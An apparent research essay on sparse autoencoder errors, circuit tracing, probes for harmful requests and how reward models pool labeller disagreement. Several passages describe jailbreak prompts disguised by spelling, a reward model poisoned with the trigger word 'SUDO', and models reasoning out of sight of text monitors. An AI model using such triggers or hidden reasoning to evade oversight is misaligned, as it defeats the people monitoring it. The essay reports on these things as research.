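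Suppose a tenth of the directions hold 80% of the variance, and the output depends only on those directions, and equally on each. Suppose also that an SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained in these directions and 50% in the others. The error in the directions that affect the output is then $0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.12$ of the total variance, and the error in the others is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$.

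| Change of a given length | Share of squared length in directions that matter | Average KL divergence, relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random vector | 10% | 1 |
| SAE error | 55% | 5.5 |
| Random vector matched to activations | 80% | 8 |

The SAE has only left some variance unexplained in the directions where most of the variance lies, yet its error looks more than five times as harmful as a uniform vector.

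There may be another reason why uniform vectors do so little. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned a real GPT-2 small activation towards a random one, and the KL divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They suggest that the network suppresses small amounts of interference between concepts. If so, a random vector would add a little to thousands of concepts at once and stay below the threshold for each, whereas an error concentrated on a few concepts could cross it.

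Heimersheim and Mendel already matched their random activations to the mean and covariance of real ones, but their comparison had a flaw in the opposite direction. They moved each activation $x$ towards a random activation $y$, along $y - x$, which adds some of $y$ but also removes some of $x$. If $x$ and $y$ are equally long and perpendicular, removing $x$ accounts for half of the step's squared length, and removing $x$ does more damage than adding something irrelevant.

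*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) corrected this by drawing two random activations, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and moving along $y_1 - y_2$. The means cancel, the covariance is $2\Sigma$, which is proportional to that of real activations, and the direction no longer includes the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test. SAE errors still shifted the output far more than uniform vectors did, but on average the new vectors had a similar effect to the errors. At layer 6 the two effects were almost equal across SAEs with very different numbers of active latents. Differences between two real activations had much the same effect as differences between random ones. However, the agreement varied considerably between layers, and the paper does not explain why. In an edit to the earlier post, Heimersheim wrote that he had become less confident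 in its results on sensitive directions.

The correction removes the main reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length. The errors still aren't harmless, since the matched vectors also disturb the model a good deal. Someone who calls the error noise because a random change would do as much damage hasn't shown that the damage is small.

The matched vectors may also be too strong a comparison. In the table, an SAE error that is merely incomplete has about two thirds of the effect of a matched vector. An error with the same effect as a matched vector would therefore have about 1.5 times the effect predicted from its spread over directions. A fairer test for hidden structure would match the random vectors to the covariance of the errors rather than the activations.

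Averages can also hide a few bad cases. For some individual tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE error with 500 random vectors per token. Many errors had about the effect expected of a random vector, but many others were far worse than nearly all of the random vectors. The second group may shrink with a better comparison than uniform random vectors, but equal averages do not show that it disappears. Someone looking for rare failures should compare the worst cases too.

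The weak comparison had also made SAEs look better than it should have. Moving an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than moving it along a uniform vector does, which seemed to show that the model uses the latents' directions. Compared with Lee and Heimersheim's matched vectors, latents from some SAEs had more effect and latents from others had less.

### Error nodes in circuit tracing

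Replacing one activation shows how much its error matters, but not how it fits into the rest of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow the whole path from prompt to answer in Anthropic's models. They used transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, from the block's input, using only a few latents at once. A latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the output of every later layer.

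They first replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Errors also compound, since each layer receives activations already changed by errors in earlier layers.

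To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the transcoders' errors back to the altered model as constants. The error at each layer and token is the real output of the MLP block minus the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The altered model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

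The researchers draw this computation as a graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the added constants, which they call error nodes. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. An error node's outgoing edges show how strongly it influences the latents and the output, but it has no incoming edges because the method doesn't explain what produced it.

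To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, they take the absolute size of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from tokens and latents instead of error nodes, with more weight on the inputs of influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the input tokens. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and latents, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are, but the traceable share is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two-step paths and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for four-step paths.

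On one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The longer paths in per-layer graphs could account for most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Since $0.80^{2.3}$ is 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is 0.40, nearly the same error per step in both graphs would produce replacement scores close to the measured ones.

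Either graph can therefore help an investigator see what activated a particular latent, but attempts to trace the model's answer back to its cause fail much more often in the per-layer graph. However, Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may skip steps that the real model takes.

Scores from typical prompts can be a poor guide to unusual ones. In one test, a model refused a harmful request disguised with irregular spelling. The researchers found latents related to refusal where the answer began, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they could not work out how the model had recognised the request. They don't find this surprising, because the text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Large errors on unusual prompts are awkward for alignment research, since people who want to get around a model's safeguards have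 good reason to write such prompts.

The error nodes also don't capture everything the method leaves unexplained. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can have few error nodes and still miss the main step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because it attends to the letter B, but not how it identified B as the correct option. The missing explanation of attention does not lower either score.

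The error nodes are also constants, so they stay the same when a researcher changes something earlier in the model, whereas the real errors would change. In tests of such changes, the effects in the altered model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The altered model may therefore match the original's output exactly on one prompt but react differently when anything changes.

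### What probes can recover from a reconstruction

If an SAE discards information that a safety monitor needs, a probe should do worse on the SAE's output than on the full activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They trained the probes on activations from layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and validated them on 1,014 more. Another 3,850 examples came from different data sets and were disguised in ways that were absent from training. For instance, some harmless requests contained harmful text, and some harmful ones included instructions meant to get past the model's safeguards.

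The team expected the ordinary linear probe to do better on familiar prompts, because it can use every number in the activation. On unfamiliar prompts, they expected better results from a $k$-sparse probe, which uses only $k$ latents. If those latents stood for concepts such as violence or danger, a probe that relied on a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

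The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did noticeably worse. Sparse probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but usually did slightly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

SAEs did help the team clean the data. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this difference before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

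Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 classification data sets. For each data set, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data, once with only the standard methods to choose from and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes gave no consistent gain when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight data sets with altered test examples, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

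The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues also cite a partial exception, a study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because the probe could take each latent's highest value over the whole prompt.

It is tempting to conclude that SAEs lose important information, but Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing does not test completeness. Even a perfect decomposition with nothing missing, he argued, might not help sparse probes to generalise better than ordinary ones. A little algebra supports him. If the SAE error were zero, the activation would be $x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. A linear probe with weights $w$ would then compute

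$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

This is already a probe on the latents, with a weight for each one. A $k$-sparse probe has only $k$ weights. If harmful intent depends on fifty latents, a probe that uses five will miss some of it even if the SAE has lost nothing.

The DeepMind researchers had another comparison that does bear on completeness. They trained probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, and these generally did slightly worse than probes on the full activation. For a fixed set of weights, the difference between the two outputs is exactly

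$$w \cdot x - w \cdot \text{Sae}(x) = w \cdot \text{SaeError}(x),$$

so the choice of a few latents can't be responsible. This is modest evidence that the error contains information about harmful intent. It does not show that the model uses that information.

In reply to Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said that the probing results were only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. The other reasons included failures on different tasks and known defects such as missing concepts. The team member also defended the comparison on practical grounds, arguing that if a monitor needs to detect harmful intent and a simple probe does it better, that counts against SAEs, whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE failed to learn. This is a good argument about which tool to use, but it doesn't show what the error contains.

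### A larger error that does less damage

SAEs that explain less variance can preserve more of the model's behaviour. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, generally leave a large reconstruction error but cause only a small KL divergence.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, obtained a similar result without training on the output. Much of the information in a layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so they fit a linear map from an earlier layer to a later one, subtracted its prediction, and trained the later SAE only on the remainder. To reconstruct the later activation, they applied the same map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and added the later SAE's output.

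On Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90% of the variance of the activations, depending on how many latents were active, while the new SAEs explained 78 to 86%. But when the researchers replaced the activations of four layers at once with SAE reconstructions, each computed from the original activation, the new SAEs raised the model's loss less at every setting. With 320 active latents per layer, they raised it from 2.260 to 2.398.

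In a harder test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and the new ones did better with 160 or more. On Gemma 2 9B, across three spacings between layers, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary ones. Even a rise of 0.74 is large, since it roughly halves the geometric mean probability of the correct next token.

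The comparison does not show which part of the variance matters, because the new SAEs also have the linear maps and can use latents from earlier layers. On Pythia, they usually did worse than ordinary SAEs at one practical task, removing a misleading cue from a classifier by switching off a few latents.

### Whether anyone needs a complete account

A partial account of a model can support the claim that something is present. If a researcher suppresses a group of latents and the model stops refusing, those latents contributed to the refusal, whatever else remains unexplained. To show that something is absent, such as a hidden goal, the researcher also has to rule out its presence in the unexplained part. Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from the hope that they would eventually list everything a model represents, so people could check the list for anything dangerous.

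After the probing results, Smith and colleagues no longer expected SAEs in their current form to provide such a list, and doubted that a single true set of concepts exists. They thought a decent approximation might still be enough to debug strange behaviour or detect deception. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a wider change of direction at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working directly on safety problems, and would judge its progress by measurable results.

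Marks had never thought a complete account was clearly worth much more than a rough one. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what to look for but lack data that distinguishes it from something else, such as when they want to tell a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's beliefs. An SAE may only need the relevant latents for that. Finding unanticipated problems is harder with an incomplete dictionary, because they could lie in the error.

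Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Jack Lindsey, who had also worked on circuit tracing, explained it in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but it now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved in particular cases, and it can work on both problems without first having a complete account of the model.

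Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks, but he doubts that this requires a second network to untangle the first. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers should directly study neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. Cammarata thinks the field misread its best-known examples. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, but he now believes it detected a V shape that the two have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

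Two later studies offer some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), who are Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, also conclude that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

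The sceptics also have reasonable objections. The same MIT Technology Review article quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neurons have not yet beaten simple probes either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

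Studying neurons directly avoids the SAE error, since neurons are part of the model and don't have to be reconstructed, but some of the model's activity still goes unexplained. A description of a neuron's main function leaves out its other activity, and researchers who examine only the most active neurons leave out the other neurons. Tigges and colleagues tested the second omission on a Qwen model by keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token and setting the others to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

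inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold, so there was more to explain in the larger model.

The limit of 2.9% is also an average over tokens. The loss could stay the same on 99 tokens out of 100 and rise on the other one by nearly three times the average loss. Before calling the weaker neurons noise, a researcher would have to check which tokens the loss rises on when those neurons are removed.

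## How a reward model turns disagreement among labellers into noise

An average can also hide a group of people. Developers usually pool the choices of many labellers and train one reward model on all of them, so each answer gets a single score, whoever reads it. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same request, the Bradley–Terry chance that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}.$$

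Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(\text{chosen}_i \text{ over } \text{rejected}_i)$$

over the $N$ comparisons in the data.

### Mild agreement and a firm split

Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair favour A. The average loss on that pair is $-0.6\ln P - 0.4\ln(1-P)$, which is smallest at $P = 0.6$, so the best score gap is

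$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41.$$

A reward model that predicts a 60% chance of A being chosen over B describes the labellers well if each of them slightly prefers A and would choose it six times out of ten. But the labels and the gap between the two rewards would be the same if 60% of the labellers always chose A and 40% always chose B. The loss remaining after training is also 0.673 in both cases, barely below the 0.693 of a coin flip.

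The variance of the choice is 0.24 in both cases. But with a firm split, all of it comes from differences between people, as most of it did in the earlier example of specialists and novices. Without a record of who gave each label, or repeated labels from the same people, the reward model treats a firm split as random variation around one shared preference.

Majority voting before training makes the gap larger. If three randomly chosen labellers judge each pair and only the majority label is kept, A wins 64.8% of the time and the gap grows to 0.61. With 101 labellers, A wins about 98% of the time and the gap is nearly 4.

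In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Bradley–Terry reward models give contested pairs smaller gaps than pairs on which people agree, and found that they did not. The team used two data sets with several labels per pair and measured how well a small gap identifies pairs on which labellers strongly favoured opposite answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when the team trained them on every label instead of the majority's. A small gap would be ambiguous anyway, because it also appears when everyone finds the two answers equally good.

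Forced choices also hide cases where several answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants could accept as many of three answers as they liked. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts a majority accepted at least two answers. Picking a single winner would discard the others. *Hidden Consensus* argues that such answers often reflect different cultural or historical perspectives. The 79% doesn't show this, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each had decided by an independent coin flip weighted to 65%, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives.

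### A small gain for most people and a large loss for the rest

Suppose answer A is worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the other 30%, while B is worth 0 to everyone. If people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 70% of comparisons and the reward model ranks it higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85.$$

But the average value of A is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -2.3.$$

A developer who trains a chatbot on these scores will push it towards the answer that does more harm than good.

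The labels record which answer each person prefers, but not by how much. If A were worth −1 to the minority instead of −10, the labels would not change, but the average value of A would be 0.4 and the reward model's higher score for A would be correct. No training method could distinguish the two cases from these labels alone.

Inconsistent choices do contain some information about the strength of a preference. If each person in the example follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values, the majority chooses A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost never does. A then wins 51.2% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.05. The majority's lapses reflect how weak its preference is, so the apparent noise is worth keeping here. With enough repeated choices from one person, an analyst could work out how strongly that person feels, but pooling the labels loses most of this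 information.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value can be lost when each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. They let values range from 0 to 1 and multiplied each difference in value by a constant $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each person labels one pair, any training method will have cases where the best answer is worth, on average, about $\beta/2$ times as much as what the method picks, or about 2.5 times as much when $\beta = 5$.

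A single Bradley–Terry reward model can do worse, with a ratio of at least about $\beta$. Developers normally keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour during this training, and under that constraint the ratio can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning instead picks a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons, and its ratio stays at about $\beta/2$ even with the constraint. These ratios are all worst cases, so they don't show how much value existing chatbots lose.

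### Hidden context and Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what a reward model's scores mean when hidden context has shaped the labels. They define hidden context to include the labeller's identity, the instructions the labeller followed, the date and random errors of judgement. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the reward model gives that information a lower score. This slightly improves the chatbot for the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

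They proved that, under certain conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. In the usual version, which *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) sets out, each voter ranks $m$ options, and an option earns $m$ minus its rank. That is one point for every option it beats. For comparisons between answers, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average chance of winning:

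$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of all choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as one half.

The proof assumes that labellers compare pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that training can give each answer any score. When the loss is at its minimum, no change to any one score can improve the fit. For every answer $a$, this requires

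$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))} = \sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side is the sum of the predicted win rates, and it increases with the score $r_a$. The right side is $m$ times the Borda count. One answer therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

With only two answers, Borda count simply picks the majority's choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows what can happen with three. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three people rank blue above red above green. Red earns 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three people out of five like blue best. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives:

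| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong by 18 percentage points. But the two errors for each colour cancel, as the equation above requires, so the fit looks perfect to anyone who checks only how often each colour wins overall. As with the straight line fitted to a curve, the misfit shows up only in a finer comparison, here between individual pairs.

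The outcome also depends on green, which nobody likes best. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. The three blue supporters could also make blue win by falsely ranking red last, which would give blue 6 points, green 5 and red 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling among the failures to expect from reward models, along with dissatisfied majorities (as in the colour example) and neglected minorities (as in the 70/30 example).

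Real reward models don't exactly meet the proof's conditions. Labellers often see only two answers to a request, and a neural network can't give every answer an independent score. The result is better read as a general tendency of pooled labels than as a prediction for a particular model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out when treating disagreement as noise is harmless. Each person's value for an answer differs from that answer's average value by some amount. If these differences are independent from one answer to another and have the same distribution for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by average value, apart from some unusual distributions. In the 70/30 example, the differences are +3.3 or −7.7 for A and always 0 for B, so the condition fails. It generally fails when some answers divide people more than others do.

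Borda count isn't always worse than average value. It limits how much one person's strong feelings can affect the result, since nobody can place an answer lower than last. This limit hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Learning a range of scores

The remedy they propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that a labeller prefers A is

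$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

A single pair of answers can't show how wide the ranges should be. A 60/40 split fits two close means with narrow ranges as well as two distant means with wide ones. Estimating the width requires comparing each answer with many others, because an answer that divides people beats good answers and loses to poor ones more often than its average score would suggest. Careless labelling of some answers would produce the same pattern, so a wide range doesn't prove that people disagree, though it is a reason to investigate.

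To summarise a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu)+\text{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

so $1 - r^2$ is a kind of fraction of variance unexplained. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. For half of the set, labellers chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. Combining the halves without saying which was which created a hidden context that the researchers knew about.

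| Labels used in training | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions $r^2$ was lowest for the combined labels, so the method detected the mixture without being given any information about it. But on the helpfulness labels alone, one version left 11% of the variance unexplained and the other left 37%. The measure therefore seems more useful for comparing data sets than for estimating how much of the variance in any one of them is due to hidden context.

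The mixture also caused a practical problem. The researchers gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases after training on harmlessness labels, 52.4% after helpfulness labels and 25.1% after both. The harmful answers were often the more helpful ones, and a single score per answer could not show that the two aims conflicted.

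When the distributional models ranked answers by the average of each range, they preferred the harmful answer in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more than the ordinary model did. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% point of each range instead, which penalises answers that might be very bad, lowered the rates to 20.3% for the normal version and 13.4% for the categorical one. With this change, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by two points for the normal version and stayed at 66.2% for the categorical one, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

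This cautious ranking would also reject A in the 70/30 example. It protects a minority from harm but can still deny them a benefit. For example, it would not help the students who need Pell Grants, because information about grants has low value for the wealthy majority and high value for the minority.

Zhang and colleagues later tried the normal version on real disagreement between labellers, with weaker results. It detected strongly contested pairs with scores of 0.55 and 0.57 on the two data sets, where guessing scores 0.5. The 0.55 is only about one standard error above chance, assuming contested pairs were as common in the test as in the whole data set. The method also predicted labellers' choices with only 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with 65 to 68% for Bradley–Terry models. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong,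 which the original leaves out. Accuracy rose to 66% and 68%, and the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58.

### Preferences and mistakes in the same choice

Even a complete record of who chose what would not show why they chose it. A labeller may pick the more confident of two answers because they like confidence, or because they mistook it for accuracy. A developer would want to follow the preference but correct the mistake.

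Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from their biases. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. One such planner ignores $R$ and always does $\pi$. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer might want short answers and choose wrongly every time. More observations don't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

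Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ together. A short program can work out the behaviour from any explanation, and another can turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation. For example, the person might want nothing and act out of habit, or be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. These absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any can be. Reversing the sign of both $p$ and $R$ also adds almost nothing to the length, and the result is a person who wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it.

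The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short. It is a plausible conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because the true one has to specify each bias in detail. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

So an analyst has to assume something about how people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that labellers choose the answer they value more at least half the time, and that how often they err depends only on the difference in value between the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will settle the rest.

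Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested that hope in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to learn how simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence planned their moves around a small grid. Learning the bias could reveal the agents' goals better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was an inaccurate planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

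For labellers, the tasks with known goals could be questions whose answers anyone can check. Suppose labellers pick the correct answer 95% of the time when it is the longer one, but only 80% of the time when it is the shorter one. If the effects of correctness and length on the score add up, the effect of length is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\right) = 0.78.$$

The labellers were supposed to choose the correct answer, so this is a mistake. If the same people choose the longer of two essays 70% of the time, the reward gap is 0.85. The known mistake would account for almost all of that gap if length misleads people equally on essays. But they may actually prefer long essays, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

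Labellers may sometimes choose an answer without having a preference. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe surveys in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion. The researchers accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But that person may instead have no preference, or may be reacting to the order of the answers.

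### Where the reward model departs from its own labels

A trained reward model's scores also contradict some of the labels it learned from. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with the 160,800 human choices in HH-RLHF. After training on these choices, the model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. These comprised 18% where it had also done so before this training and 8% where it had previously scored the chosen answer higher.

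A reward model can contradict 26% of labels without being at fault. If people split 74 to 26 on every pair, a perfect Bradley–Terry model would always favour the majority's answer and still contradict 26% of individual labels. Revel and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern in the mismatches. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of each answer, and derived its choices from those judgements. It favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human choice 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with that choice both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times.

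If the reward model's mismatches were unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo's, the two rates should have been similar. The mismatches are therefore partly predictable, but we can't tell from this whether the labeller or the models were wrong. Both models will probably contradict the label if the labeller clicked the wrong button, or if the models share a bias that people don't have. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the misfit to noisy or ambiguous pairs, and suspect that the two models also have similar internal representations of helpfulness and harmlessness.

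Changing the style of an answer without changing its meaning is a better test of bias. Researchers had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the data, then analysed pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the human choice fell from 74% of pairs to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of a new mismatch rose by 13%. The effect is small, but a real preference for the better answer should hardly depend on tone.

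### Preferences that flip when only the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied larger failures of this kind. A reward model's preference is unstable if it ranks two answers correctly but reverses them after an edit that changes neither their meaning nor which one humans prefer. The researchers changed the text in three ways. They had GPT-4o keep replacing the words that most affected the score until the preference flipped. They added a warning to the better answer and a note calling the worse one helpful and safe. They also inserted the trigger word "SUDO" into text scored by a reward model that had been deliberately poisoned during training.

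The paper's explanation is brittle features, which are patterns that predict people's choices in the training data but stop doing so when the wording changes. To find them, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the reward models' activations, then trained a small classifier to distinguish altered pairs that had flipped from the originals. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier detected paraphrases in HH-RLHF with 94.6% accuracy from SAE latents, but only 50.9% from raw activations.

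That is a much bigger advantage for SAEs than Kantamneni and colleagues found in their 113 data sets. The classifier may have done worse because it was given only the average activation of each answer, and averaging can hide a signal present in only a few words. The SAE processes each word before the averaging. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of rewriting instead of the cause of the flip. Testing it on paraphrases that did not flip the preference would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

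Switching off the suspicious latents tests more directly whether they cause the flips. In the Llama-based model, this restored the correct preference in 29.5% of the pairs that paraphrasing had flipped, so those latents probably contributed to some of the flips. It also reversed 14% of the unaltered pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. In another reward model, based on Qwen3 4B, the same treatment reduced accuracy on a general test from 83% to about 60%.

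Switching off the suspicious latents may not cause all of that damage. The method also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the SAE error. Using the reconstruction without switching off any latents would show how much of the damage comes from discarding the error.

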